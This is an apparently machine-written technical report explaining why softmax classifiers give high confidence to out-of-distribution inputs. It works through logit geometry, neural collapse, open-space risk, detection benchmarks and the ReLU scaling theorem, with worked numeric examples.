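# Feature bleed in softmax classifiers: why out-of-distribution inputs get high confidence, and whether margin losses prevent it

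## Confidence, features and out-of-distribution inputs

A neural classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, chosen before training, and attaches a probability to its choice. In use, it also receives inputs that belong to none of those classes, such as a photograph of a teapot given to a classifier of animals, or a scan showing a disease that was not in the training set. The classifier still returns a class, often with a high probability. Researchers call such an input out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a source or class that the training data did not contain. Inputs of the same kind as the training data are in-distribution. The practical worry is that the classifier will fail without warning. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical diagnosis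 model that keeps classifying confidently when it should pass a difficult case to a human.

### From feature vector to probability

The layers of a network turn an input into a feature vector, written z, which is the list of activations in the last hidden layer. A final linear layer holds one class weight vector for each class. The dot product of that vector with z, plus a constant called the bias, is the class's score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. If ℓᵢ is the logit of class i,

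pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the classes on the list. The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence.

A toy classifier has two features, no biases and three classes, with weight vectors (2, 0) for cat, (−1, 2) for dog and (−1, −2) for horse. A photograph of a cat produces the feature vector z = (2, 1), so the logits are 4, 0 and −4. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 1 and 0.02, and dividing each by the total gives 98.2% for cat, 1.8% for dog and 0.03% for horse. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, cat's lead of 4 over dog becomes odds of about 55 to 1.

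Suppose a photograph of a teapot produces z = (1.5, 0.5). The logits are 3, −0.5 and −2.5, and the classifier returns "cat" with 96.7% confidence.

Softmax cannot return "none of these". The three probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering dog and horse raises cat. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits. Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the output doesn't show whether the picture matches all three classes poorly. The 96.7% is the probability of cat assuming the picture shows a cat, a dog or a horse. For a teapot, the best softmax can do is give each class a third, and it would do the same for an animal that looked equally like all three. Softmax has one kind of output for both cases, which Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) distinguish in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*. A digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 is ambiguous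 between known classes, while a picture of clothing is unlike anything a digit classifier was trained on.

### Feature bleed and its neighbours

The teapot is an example of "feature bleed", which in this report means that an out-of-distribution input's feature vector lies, for whatever reason, in a region where softmax confidence is high. The term is informal and does not appear to be standard in the research literature. Three other failures look similar if we examine only the classifier's inputs and outputs.

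Miscalibration is a mismatch between confidence and accuracy on inputs that belong to one of the classifier's known classes. For example, a classifier is miscalibrated if it is correct on only 80% of the animals to which it assigns 95% confidence. An engineer can measure and correct this using only held-out examples of cats, dogs and horses, so good calibration on known classes gives no assurance about inputs from unknown ones, such as a teapot.

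In an ordinary misclassification, such as a dog labelled "cat", the correct label was available but the classifier scored another one higher. Softmax confidence helps detect both these errors and OOD inputs such as teapots, but not equally well. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared a large set of confidence scores on a convolutional network and a vision transformer. Scores computed from the softmax probabilities were best at detecting ordinary errors on both networks. For OOD inputs, the best scores varied with the architecture and with how far the inputs lay from the training data.

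Unlike an adversarial example, feature bleed can happen with an unaltered photograph. To make an adversarial example, someone takes a picture of a known class and searches for a change that is too small for a person to notice but changes the classifier's label.

### Near, far and open-set

OOD inputs are called near if they resemble the training classes and far if they don't. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, images from the hundred other classes of CIFAR-100 are near, and close-up photographs of textures are far. In the related field of open-set recognition, as defined in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), a classifier trains on some of the classes in a dataset and is then tested on all of them, so images from the new classes have the same camera,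 cropping and style as the training images.

OOD benchmarks usually use a different dataset, which changes the style as well as the categories. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) distinguishes semantic shift, where a new category appears, from covariate shift, where a familiar category looks different. In the paper's example, a driving system has learned to recognise cars by day, so a bicycle is a semantic shift and a car at night is a covariate shift. Only semantic shift produces inputs for which all of the classifier's labels are wrong.

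Papers disagree about which datasets are "near" and which are "far". Of two papers that propose detectors, *DAVIS* (2026) classes the test sets NINCO and ImageNet-O as near, while *MM++* (2026) classes both as far. *MM++* also includes ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R in its near group, though Wang and colleagues use them as examples of covariate shift. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured distances between datasets with a separate image-and-text model and grouped them with a clustering algorithm rather than by judgement. This put house numbers from street photographs, usually considered far from CIFAR-10, in the middle group. A result for "near OOD" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which datasets were used.

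### Detection needs only a ranking

A detector assigns each input a number, and the user picks a cut-off below which the system rejects the input. Three common scores come straight from the logits. The maximum softmax probability is the softmax confidence itself. The maximum logit is the largest ℓᵢ before softmax. The energy score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials, log Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ), and some papers flip its sign. For the toy classifier they come to:

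| Input | Logits (cat, dog, horse) | Max. softmax probability | Max. logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4, 0, −4 | 98.2% | 4.00 | 4.02 |
| Teapot | 3, −0.5, −2.5 | 96.7% | 3.00 | 3.03 |

When one class dominates, the energy score is nearly equal to the maximum logit. Both scores retain the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Subtracting 100 from every logit lowers both scores by 100 but leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

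All three scores put the cat above the teapot. A 96.7% probability that a teapot is a cat is far too high, but a cut-off at 97.5% still sorts these two pictures correctly. Overconfidence and detectability are separate properties, and the usual metrics measure only detectability. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random in-distribution input gets a higher score than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. FPR95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs that score above the cut-off that accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. With a thousand pictures of each kind, an FPR95 of 51% means that this cut-off accepts 950 in-distribution pictures and 510 OOD ones. Both metrics depend only on the order of the scores, so a classifier could give every OOD input at least 95% confidence and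 still reach an AUROC of 100%.

### Fooling images and the softmax baseline

Two findings from the mid-2010s seem to conflict unless confidence is distinguished from ranking. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for the worst case with an evolutionary algorithm. It mutated images at random and kept a mutant whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image had received. For every digit, it took fewer than 50 generations to produce static that no person would recognise but that LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

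AlexNet, trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet, was harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated individual pixels, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes passed 99%. An encoding that favours symmetry and repetition raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 generations. The search had trouble finding high-confidence images for the many breeds of dog and cat. One possible explanation from the team was that an image has to score high for Japanese spaniel and low for Blenheim spaniel at the same time, which follows from the shared denominator. They also thought that the larger number of dog and cat images in training might have made the network harder to fool on those classes.

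Nguyen and colleagues tried the obvious fix of adding the missing "none of these" class, and retrained the networks with the fooling images in it. For LeNet, fifteen rounds of this brought no improvement, even though the extra class made up a quarter of the training set by the end. For ImageNet, a single round cut the median confidence on new fooling images from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network had learned the style of the generator, so it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, which people had bred with the same encoding, into the extra class. The researchers' leading explanation for the high confidence on fooling images was that a classifier divides up the input space, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the region the training examples occupy.

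Hendrycks and Gimpel tested classifiers on random noise and ordinary data from other datasets, without searching for inputs that would get high confidence. They measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated these OOD inputs from correctly classified test data. Confidence was again too high. A digit classifier gave Gaussian noise 91% confidence on average, but the AUROC was still 90% because real digits scored even higher. Scenes shown to a CIFAR-10 classifier averaged 72% confidence, with an AUROC of 95%. The method was weakest when the OOD data resembled the training data. The AUROC fell to 75% for newsgroup posts on held-out subjects, and to 61% for blog text given to a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper articles. The tagger's mean confidence on the blog text was 93%.

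The two papers are compatible. The fooling images establish that confident regions exist away from the training data and that a search can reach them, but not how often an ordinary photograph falls in one. The mean confidences in the baseline experiments suggest that this happened often, even though in-distribution inputs still tended to get higher confidence. Those networks were small by present standards, but the pattern persisted. Across later datasets and architectures, Pearce and colleagues found that softmax confidence had an AUROC of 75% to 99%, and that purpose-built modifications typically added only 1 to 5 points.

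### Where the benchmarks stand

The simple scores still do well on small images. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six OOD datasets, where average AUROC was 93.41% for maximum softmax probability, 94.38% for maximum logit and 94.53% for energy. On their larger benchmarks, with a ResNet-50, the averages dropped to 78.11%, 79.33% and 79.35%, and the small advantage of the two logit scores came entirely from covariate shift. On new categories alone, all three scores had AUROCs between 80.6% and 80.8%, so using raw logits instead of softmax confidence barely improved detection of the inputs that matter to feature bleed.

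The literature reports much higher numbers, but some need discounting because researchers have long used OOD samples to tune or fit their detectors. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) chose two settings of its detector, ODIN, on OOD samples and cut the false positive rate at 95% acceptance from 34.7% to 4.3%. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, measured how much such fitting can inflate scores. They fitted detectors on half of an OOD dataset and scored them on the other half, then repeated the test with that dataset left out of the fitting. A linear detector on the feature vector scored 98.91% AUROC on ImageNet the first way and 91.65% the second. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 94.51% to 74.70%, below the 80.84% of a distance-based score that used no OOD data. Most of the apparent gain came from recognizing a particular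 dataset, much as the retrained AlexNet had learned the look of generated images. Choosing a single constant on a benchmark's designated validation set did not cause this problem, so the warning applies to more flexible fits.

*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the hardest recent test, using labelling mistakes in ImageNet. It collects 655 validation pictures that carry an ImageNet label but show something outside the thousand classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labelled as an electric ray. The paper tests 21 detectors on eight supervised classifiers. The best pairing, a large self-supervised model with a distance-based detector, had an FPR95 of 64.4%, and no combination tested, including those with vision-language models, got below 51%. These pictures are near OOD because the people who checked ImageNet's labels had already mistaken each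 one for a known class, so the rates apply to difficult cases. For EVA02-L, a strong classifier, the best available detector missed 3.8 times as large a share of these pictures as of those in NINCO.

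## Why a linear softmax layer is confident over unbounded regions

A softmax layer keeps no record of where the training features lay. Its comparison of two classes depends only on z and on the weight vectors and biases of those classes. Dividing pᵢ by pⱼ cancels the sum they share, and taking the logarithm gives

log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ = (wᵢ − wⱼ)·z + (bᵢ − bⱼ),

where wᵢ and bᵢ are the weight vector and bias of class i. These log-odds are linear in z. They equal zero on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the feature space, and this surface is the boundary between the two classes. On the side where class i is ahead,

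log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = (distance from the boundary) × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖,

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector.

In the toy classifier, the boundary between cat and dog is a line through the origin, and the difference between the two weight vectors, (3, −2), has length 3.61. The cat photograph at (2, 1) is 1.11 from the line, so its cat logit exceeds its dog logit by 4 (1.11 × 3.61). The teapot at (1.5, 0.5) is 0.97 from the line, so its cat logit is higher by 3.5, and softmax gives odds of 33 to 1 for cat over dog.

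With more than two classes, the confidence of the winning class i combines its log-odds against every rival:

pᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σⱼ≠ᵢ exp(−(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ))).

Confidence therefore rises as z moves away from all the boundaries of the predicted class. The formula does not measure the distance from z to any training example.

### Regions without an outer edge

The classifier predicts class i wherever the log-odds of i against every other class are positive. Without biases, this region is a cone with its tip at the origin, so if it contains z, it also contains every positive multiple of z. Doubling the teapot's feature vector to (3, 1) doubles the logits to 6, −1 and −5 and raises the probability of cat from 96.7% to 99.9%. Tripling it raises the probability to 99.997%. Confidence along this ray approaches 100% even if no cat in the training set produced a feature vector in that part of the space.

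Biases can confine a class to a bounded region. With a single feature, weights of −1, 0 and 1 and biases of 0, 1 and 0, the middle class wins only between −1 and 1. But a class has an unbounded confident region if, in some direction, its logit grows faster than every other logit, because moving far enough in that direction outweighs any bias. When all the weight vectors have the same length, class i's weight vector wᵢ is such a direction, since no other vector of that length has as large a dot product with wᵢ. Pearce and colleagues found small biases and weight vectors of similar length in the final layers of several trained architectures, so in practice we can expect each class to have an unbounded confident region.

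*Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) gives the same diagnosis. Each logit divides feature space into a positive and a negative side, which leads directly to high confidence far from the training examples. The paper proposes fixing this with a training loss based only on distances.

Pearce and colleagues derived the direction in which softmax uncertainty grows fastest and found that, for any feature vector z, it is a weighted sum of differences between class weight vectors. Confidence therefore falls only when z moves towards the regions of other classes. The researchers compared softmax confidence with a score that estimates the density of training features in each part of the space. Under that score, uncertainty grows in the direction away from the clusters of training data, which is closer to what an engineer would want for an out-of-distribution input.

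### Length, angle and temperature

A dot product is a product of two lengths and the cosine of an angle, so, leaving out the bias,

ℓᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θᵢ,

where θᵢ is the angle between z and wᵢ. The feature norm ‖z‖ multiplies every logit equally. It can't change which class wins, but it does change the size of the win.

Temperature scaling corrects an overconfident classifier by dividing all the logits by a constant T, where a T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together. Without biases, making the feature vector z four times longer has the same effect as setting T to a quarter, so the norm of z acts as an inverse temperature. Pearce and colleagues proved that shortening z lowers softmax confidence for any arrangement of the weight vectors. Cosine logits remove this effect because they leave out the lengths of both z and the weight vectors.

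A case with two features shows how quickly confidence takes over. Take three classes with weight vectors of length 1, pointing 120 degrees apart, and no biases. If z has norm r and lies θ degrees from the nearest weight vector, its confidence is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−√3 r sin(60° − θ)) + exp(−√3 r sin(60° + θ))).

The angle θ runs from 0 on a class's axis to 60 degrees on the boundary with a neighbouring class. At norm 5 and 30 degrees off the axis, the logits are 4.33, 0 and −4.33, and the confidence is 98.7%. The table lists other cases, and its last column gives the share of all directions in the plane where confidence is at least 90%.

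| Feature norm | On the class axis | 30° off the axis | 50° off the axis | Directions with at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.1% | 62.6% | 51.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 90.9% | 82.8% | 63.0% | 18% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 81.8% | 75% |
| 20 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 94% |

A vector 50 degrees from its class axis is only 10 degrees from the boundary, but at norm 20 it still gets 99.8% confidence because the uncertain zone has a nearly constant width. Far from the origin, confidence is below 90% only within 1.27 units of a boundary, while the distance between boundaries keeps growing. So the share of directions that fall in the three uncertain strips shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the norm.

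The norm a feature vector needs for high confidence grows slowly with the number of classes. If the weight vectors have length 1 and are evenly spread, a feature vector pointing along its class's weight vector reaches 90% confidence at norm 1.9 for three classes, 4.0 for ten and 9.1 for a thousand.

### Directions that softmax ignores

Unlike the two-feature example, real feature spaces have many more dimensions than the classifier uses. ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 features. Softmax depends on z only through differences such as (w₁ − w₂)·z, and with ten classes, at most nine of these differences are independent. That leaves at least 512 − 9 = 503 independent directions in which z can move any distance without changing any probability.

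*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes two sources of these directions. If the ten weight vectors are independent, 502 directions are perpendicular to all of them and leave every logit unchanged. One more direction raises all ten logits by the same amount, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The maximum logit and the energy score change along this last direction, but no score computed from the logits alone can change along the other 502.

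The paper then uses the singular value decomposition of the weight matrix to rank the other directions by how strongly they affect the logits. It groups the directions that have only a slight effect with those that have none, and argues that this "insignificant" part of the feature vector is useful for detecting OOD inputs.

The ignored directions can either worsen feature bleed or reduce it. Suppose the toy classifier gains a third feature, to which all three classes give zero weight. A teapot at (1.5, 0.5, 1000) is then a thousand units from any ordinary cat and still gets 96.7% confidence. But if the length of z is fixed, a larger component in an ignored direction means smaller components in the others. Pearce and colleagues showed that rotating a vector out of the space spanned by the weight vectors lowers softmax confidence in the same way as shortening the vector. In the 120-degree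 example with a third feature added, a vector of norm 5 on its class axis has 99.9% confidence. Rotating it 60 degrees out of the plane lowers this to 95.5%, and rotating it 80 degrees lowers it to 65%.

This makes high confidence less of a problem in high-dimensional feature spaces than the two-dimensional picture suggests. A random direction in 512 dimensions puts on average 9/512 of its squared length, or 1.8%, into the nine directions that softmax uses. A random vector of norm 20 therefore gets about the same confidence as a vector of norm 2.7 lying entirely in those nine directions. The high-confidence regions are still unbounded, but a random vector has to be much longer to reach them. Feature vectors from a trained network are not random, so where they fall has to be measured.

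### How much of the space is confident

In open-set recognition, Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure of how much unfamiliar territory a classifier claims. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018), in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition*, set out the definition. Let S be the whole space under consideration and O the open space, the part of S that is far from all known data. Let f equal 1 where the classifier assigns some known class and 0 where it rejects. The open space risk is then

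R(f) = ∫_O f / ∫_S f,

the fraction of the claimed space that lies far from the data. The measure is more a way of stating the problem than a quantity to estimate, because nobody knows in advance where the unknown classes will appear.

An ordinary softmax classifier never rejects an input, so f is 1 everywhere. In the 120-degree example, suppose that all the training features lie within 6 units of the origin and that S is a disc of radius 20. The open space risk is then 91%, and it approaches 100% as the disc grows. At radius 20, rejecting inputs below 90% confidence raises the risk to 94%, because it removes a larger share of the area near the origin, where the training data are, than of the area farther out.

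Scheirer and colleagues proposed choosing a classifier that minimises the open space risk plus a multiple of its error on the training data. Their 1-vs-Set machine started from a support vector machine, which separates a class from everything else with a single hyperplane. Geng and colleagues describe the problem it addressed as classifiers assigning too much space to the known classes. The 1-vs-Set machine added a second hyperplane parallel to the first and accepted only inputs in the slab between them. The slab is bounded in the direction perpendicular to the planes but unlimited in every direction parallel to them.

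Yousefzadeh (2023), in *An Ambiguity Measure for Recognizing the Unknowns in Deep Learning*, tried to replace the general worry with guarantees. The starting point is a lower bound on confidence. Let ρ be the smallest distance between any two class weight vectors and K the number of classes. If z lies at least δ from every boundary of its class, the winning logit leads each rival by at least δρ, so

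softmax confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−δρ)).

The bound holds everywhere, near the training data or far from it, and so being close to a boundary is the only possible reason for low confidence. (The paper also states a tighter version that uses only the weight vector of the class across the nearest boundary. That version can fail, because the nearest class is not always the one with the second-highest logit, as the paper itself remarks.)

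Yousefzadeh reports ρ = 0.876 for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. At that value, any feature vector at least 3 units from the boundaries gets at least 60% confidence, and one about 5 units away gets at least 90%. A matching upper bound limits confidence to 60% within 0.42 units of a boundary.

The next step turns distances into volumes. Pixel values have a limited range, so a network can't produce arbitrarily long feature vectors from real images, and Yousefzadeh encloses everything it could produce in a cube from −a to a along each feature. With two classes, the uncertain zone is a slab around one hyperplane. No flat slice through the cube can be larger than √2 times one of its faces, so the share of the cube with confidence of at least τ is at least

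1 − √2 δ/a, where δ = log(τ/(1 − τ)) / ρ.

The number of features does not appear in this bound. A further result subtracts the smallest box that contains all the training features, leaving a region where the classifier is confident but there is no training data. In high dimensions, this subtraction removes very little volume. If the training data covered half the range of each of 768 features, the box would fill 2⁻⁷⁶⁸ of the cube, or about one part in 10²³¹.

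The paper concludes that the regions of unjustified confidence are "considerably large", but its transformer example doesn't support that, and the preprint appeared without experimental results. The transformer's cube has 768 dimensions and a diagonal of 110, so a is about 2. For two classes with the same ρ, the lower bound on the share of the cube with 90% confidence is then negative, so it guarantees nothing. A direct estimate for ten classes suggests that hardly any of the cube is that confident. To reach 90%, a logit has to exceed the average of the other nine by at least 4.4, but at a random point in this cube the standard deviation of that difference is only about 0.8, leaving biases aside. Most of a random point's length lies in directions that don't affect the softmax output. If the cube were ten times wider, the two-class bound would guarantee 90% confidence in 82% of it.

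The log-odds derivation therefore holds far enough from the origin in feature space. Whether a particular network's feature vectors reach that region depends on their lengths and on the network's weights.

### The valid OOD region

Open space risk and the volume bounds both use a fixed threshold for what counts as too confident. Detection only requires ranking inputs by confidence, so a threshold based on the classifier's confidence on its own training data is more useful. Pearce and colleagues define the valid OOD region as the set of feature vectors for which the classifier is more uncertain than it is for at least a share 1 − ε of the training distribution. If ε is 5%, this region contains exactly the vectors that a cut-off accepting 95% of in-distribution inputs would reject, and the FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that fall outside the region.

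For two classes with opposite weight vectors, the region where inputs are detected as OOD is a band between two hyperplanes parallel to the decision boundary. The training data determine the band's width, and an OOD input is detected only if it is closer to the boundary than 95% of the training data are. With three or more classes, the region is approximately a union of such bands. This approximation is accurate far from the origin, except near the places where boundaries meet. The true region is larger there.

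Suppose that 95% of the training features in the 120-degree example have confidence above 98%. The valid OOD region then contains every vector shorter than about 3.1 and every vector within 2.2 units of a boundary. This region covers 45% of directions at norm 5 but only 11% at norm 20, so a long feature vector goes undetected in most directions.

Ambiguous training examples, such as digits halfway between a 1 and a 7, shrink the valid OOD region for softmax confidence, because the confidence cut-off has to be lower to accept them. Pearce and colleagues also define a valid OOD region for a density score, which is everything outside the training clusters, regardless of the decision boundaries. The density score will usually identify an input as OOD if softmax confidence does, but it often catches OOD inputs that softmax confidence misses.

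### Neural collapse

Weight vectors 120 degrees apart may seem an artificial choice, but training tends to produce something close to it. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after the classifier already gets nearly every training example right. They trained 480 models, covering three families of convolutional network and seven image datasets with equal numbers of examples per class, and tracked the last-layer features. Four changes occurred together, which they named neural collapse:

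- The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from the average of all the features, the class means approach equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as possible.
- Each class weight vector comes to point in the same direction as its class mean.
- The classifier's choice approaches a simple rule, which is to pick the class whose mean is nearest.

If K vectors of length L are evenly spread, they sum to zero, and this determines the equal angle θ between each pair. The squared length of the sum is KL² + K(K − 1)L² cos θ, and setting it to zero gives cos θ = −1/(K − 1). The angle is 120 degrees for three classes, about 96 degrees for ten, and barely more than 90 degrees for a thousand.

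Networks move in this direction because of the usual training loss, cross-entropy. The loss on an example is −log p, where p is the probability given to the correct class. Since p never quite reaches 1, a larger lead for the correct class always lowers the loss. Pearce and colleagues proved that, with class means of fixed length and a penalty on long weight vectors, the loss is lowest when the layout is evenly spread, with tight clusters, aligned weight vectors and no biases.

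The result requires at least K − 1 features, because fewer dimensions don't have room for K evenly spread vectors. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) gives the same limit and adds that the network has to train past zero error. Real networks only approximate this layout. In those Pearce and colleagues examined, the weight vectors of related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in somewhat similar directions when there were many classes. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) tracks how even the layout has become during training by measuring the spread of the angles between class weight vectors.

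Neural collapse might seem to solve the problem, since picking the nearest class mean sounds like a rule about distance to the training data. But the rule only compares distances. With μᵢ as the mean of class i,

‖z − μᵢ‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·μᵢ + ‖μᵢ‖².

The term ‖z‖², which grows as z moves away from all the class means, is the same for every class and drops out of the comparison. If the means have equal length, the last term drops out too. The classifier then compares only dot products, which gives the same unbounded regions as before, so even a feature vector a thousand units from every class mean is still assigned to the class with the nearest one.

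Collapse can still help detection, because tight clusters leave more space between classes. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a VGG17 network trained on a hundred ImageNet classes, using four OOD datasets. Layers with more collapse were better for detection (correlation 0.77), but their features were less useful for learning new categories (correlation −0.60). Layers of one network differ in many ways besides collapse, so these correlations alone don't show that collapse is the cause.

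The researchers built a network to exploit this trade-off. A penalty on crowded features limits collapse in the main body of the network, which supplies features for new tasks. An added block before the classifier has fixed, evenly spread weights that encourage collapse, and the detector uses the output of the whole network. They report good results on both new tasks and detection. However, neural collapse describes where the features of training inputs go, and doesn't predict where the features of an out-of-distribution input, such as a teapot, will go.

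### Frozen weight layouts

Pearce and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the weight vectors matters in itself. They took a small LeNet with 16 features, froze the final layer's weight vectors in various arrangements, and trained the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits. The OOD inputs were pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST. They ran each arrangement three times and compared it with a network whose final layer was trained normally.

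All the layouts reached a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but they differed widely in how well they detected clothing. Only the evenly spread layout and the normally trained layer achieved a high AUROC. The other layouts also ended with a higher training loss, which fits the theory that ordinary training favours even spacing.

One of the poor layouts, called a sandwich, has two weight vectors pointing in opposite directions and a third at right angles to both. A calculation in two dimensions suggests why it does badly. The calculation places every training feature on its own class axis at norm 5 and uses weight vectors of length 1. In the even layout, each class gets 99.9% confidence, and no other vector of that norm gets as much. In the sandwich, the middle class gets only 98.7%, because the other two weight vectors are closer to its own. The cut-off has to drop to 98.7% to accept the middle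 class, and about 40% of all directions at norm 5 then score above it. A real network could partly compensate by giving the middle class longer feature vectors, so the figure is only an illustration.

In the sandwich arrangement, turning a vector toward an unfamiliar direction can also raise its confidence. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, a vector of length 1 that lies along one of the opposed weight vectors has 66.5% confidence. Turning it 26 degrees away from that axis, and away from the middle class, raises its confidence to 70.0%. When the weight vectors are evenly spread, this can't happen with two or three classes, and Pearce and colleagues prove a similar result for large numbers of classes.

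The experiment used three classes, one small network and one OOD dataset, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models. It does isolate the layout as a cause, which a comparison between layers or between separately trained networks can't do. But an even layout isn't enough by itself to prevent high confidence on OOD inputs. Pearce and colleagues also trained a small network on points in a plane, and it learned a well-spaced layout much like that of the digit classifier. The digit classifier mapped clothing to the uncertain zone, but this network gave high confidence to points far from its training data, because moving away from the data mostly made the feature vector longer.

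## Scaling an input away from the training data

The unbounded confident regions described so far lie in feature space, and an input reaches one only if the network gives it a long enough feature vector. In the most common kind of network, which is built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), multiplying the input by a large number is enough. A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, for almost any input x, the softmax confidence at αx approaches 100% as the number α grows.

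The theorem covers convolutional and residual networks, average and max pooling, and leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. It requires one mild condition on the weights, but otherwise holds regardless of what the network learned or how well.

### Why one logit wins

For any input, each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off. Once we fix which units are on, every remaining operation is a multiplication by constants or an addition, so the whole network reduces to

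f(x) = Vx + a,

where V is a matrix with one row for each class and a is a list of constants. Each unit's on-off state places x on one side of a flat boundary. The inputs that share a pattern therefore form a convex piece of input space, meaning that a straight line between two points of the piece never leaves it. A network with N units has at most 2ᴺ patterns, so the number of pieces is finite.

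As α increases, αx moves along a ray from the origin. The ray can't leave a piece and come back, because convexity would put the whole stretch in between inside the piece. There are finitely many pieces, so the ray eventually stays in one.

In that last piece V and a are fixed. With vᵢ as the row of V for class i, the lead of class k over class i is

fₖ(αx) − fᵢ(αx) = α (vₖ − vᵢ)·x + (aₖ − aᵢ).

Let k be the class with the largest vₖ·x. The gap between αvₖ·x and the same term for any other class grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay the same, so confidence approaches 100%.

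For example, a very small network could tell cats from dogs using a single number x. Its cat logit is max(0, x − 1) and its dog logit is max(0, 3 − x), so the slopes of the logits change only at x = 1 and x = 3. At x = 1.5 the network predicts "dog" with 73% confidence. Doubling x to 3 gives "cat" with 88%, and quadrupling it to 6 gives "cat" with 99.3%. Beyond 3 the dog logit stays at zero while the cat logit keeps growing. The class predicted far from the training data can therefore differ from the class predicted for the original input.

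### Ties, identical rows and temperature

The theorem requires that no piece has two identical rows in V. If the two leading classes had the same row, the lead of one over the other would stop growing. Hein and colleagues find identical rows hard to imagine in a normally trained network unless its output is constant. They can occur in a very small network. For example, a network whose only hidden unit is max(0, x) gives the same output for every negative x. Enforcing identical rows during training would be one way to escape the theorem, but Hein and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to do this.

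"Almost any" excludes inputs for which classes tie exactly for first place. Two classes with different rows tie only if (vₖ − vᵢ)·x = 0, which holds only on a hyperplane, a set with no volume. Scaling such an input moves it parallel to the boundary between the two classes, so the odds between them settle at a constant.

Temperature scaling can't remove the effect, because the top logit's lead still grows without limit after it is divided by a constant. In the cat-and-dog network, a temperature of 10 only moves the point of 99.3% confidence from x = 6 to x = 51. Rejecting inputs with low confidence doesn't help either, since the scaled inputs have the highest confidence. Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could solve the problem, and noted that radial basis networks don't have it because their logits shrink with distance from the training examples.

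### Scaling noise images

We can't tell from the limit how large α has to be. To measure this, Hein and colleagues trained a LeNet on MNIST (handwritten digits) and residual networks on SVHN (house numbers from street photographs), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each image of uniform random noise, they looked for the smallest α, starting from 1, that gave 99.9% confidence. They then projected the scaled images back into the valid range by setting every pixel value above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence.

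| Training set | Median α for 99.9% confidence | Over 95% confidence after projection | Pixel values set to 1 at the median α |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 33% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 90% |

The medians come from 10,000 trials. The last column is calculated as 1 − 1/α, the share of values that scaling by α pushes past the limit when the noise is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

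The theorem concerns the limit as the scaling factor goes to infinity, but these factors are small. Training the networks to give low confidence on noise raised the median factor to 3 × 10¹⁵ on MNIST, but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100.

### One extreme value, several networks

In practice, one input value is more likely to be far off than all of them at once. If a nurse records a blood test in micrograms instead of milligrams, one number becomes a thousand times too large and the others stay correct. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2021) extends the argument to a single growing input value and to other measures of uncertainty.

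Some of these measures need several predictions for the same input. An engineer can get them from an ensemble of separately trained networks, or by running one network repeatedly with random units switched off. The paper studies four measures:

- the maximum softmax probability
- the class variance, which is how much the class probabilities differ between predictions
- the predictive entropy, which is how evenly the averaged prediction spreads over the classes
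- the approximate mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the separate predictions, and so isolates disagreement

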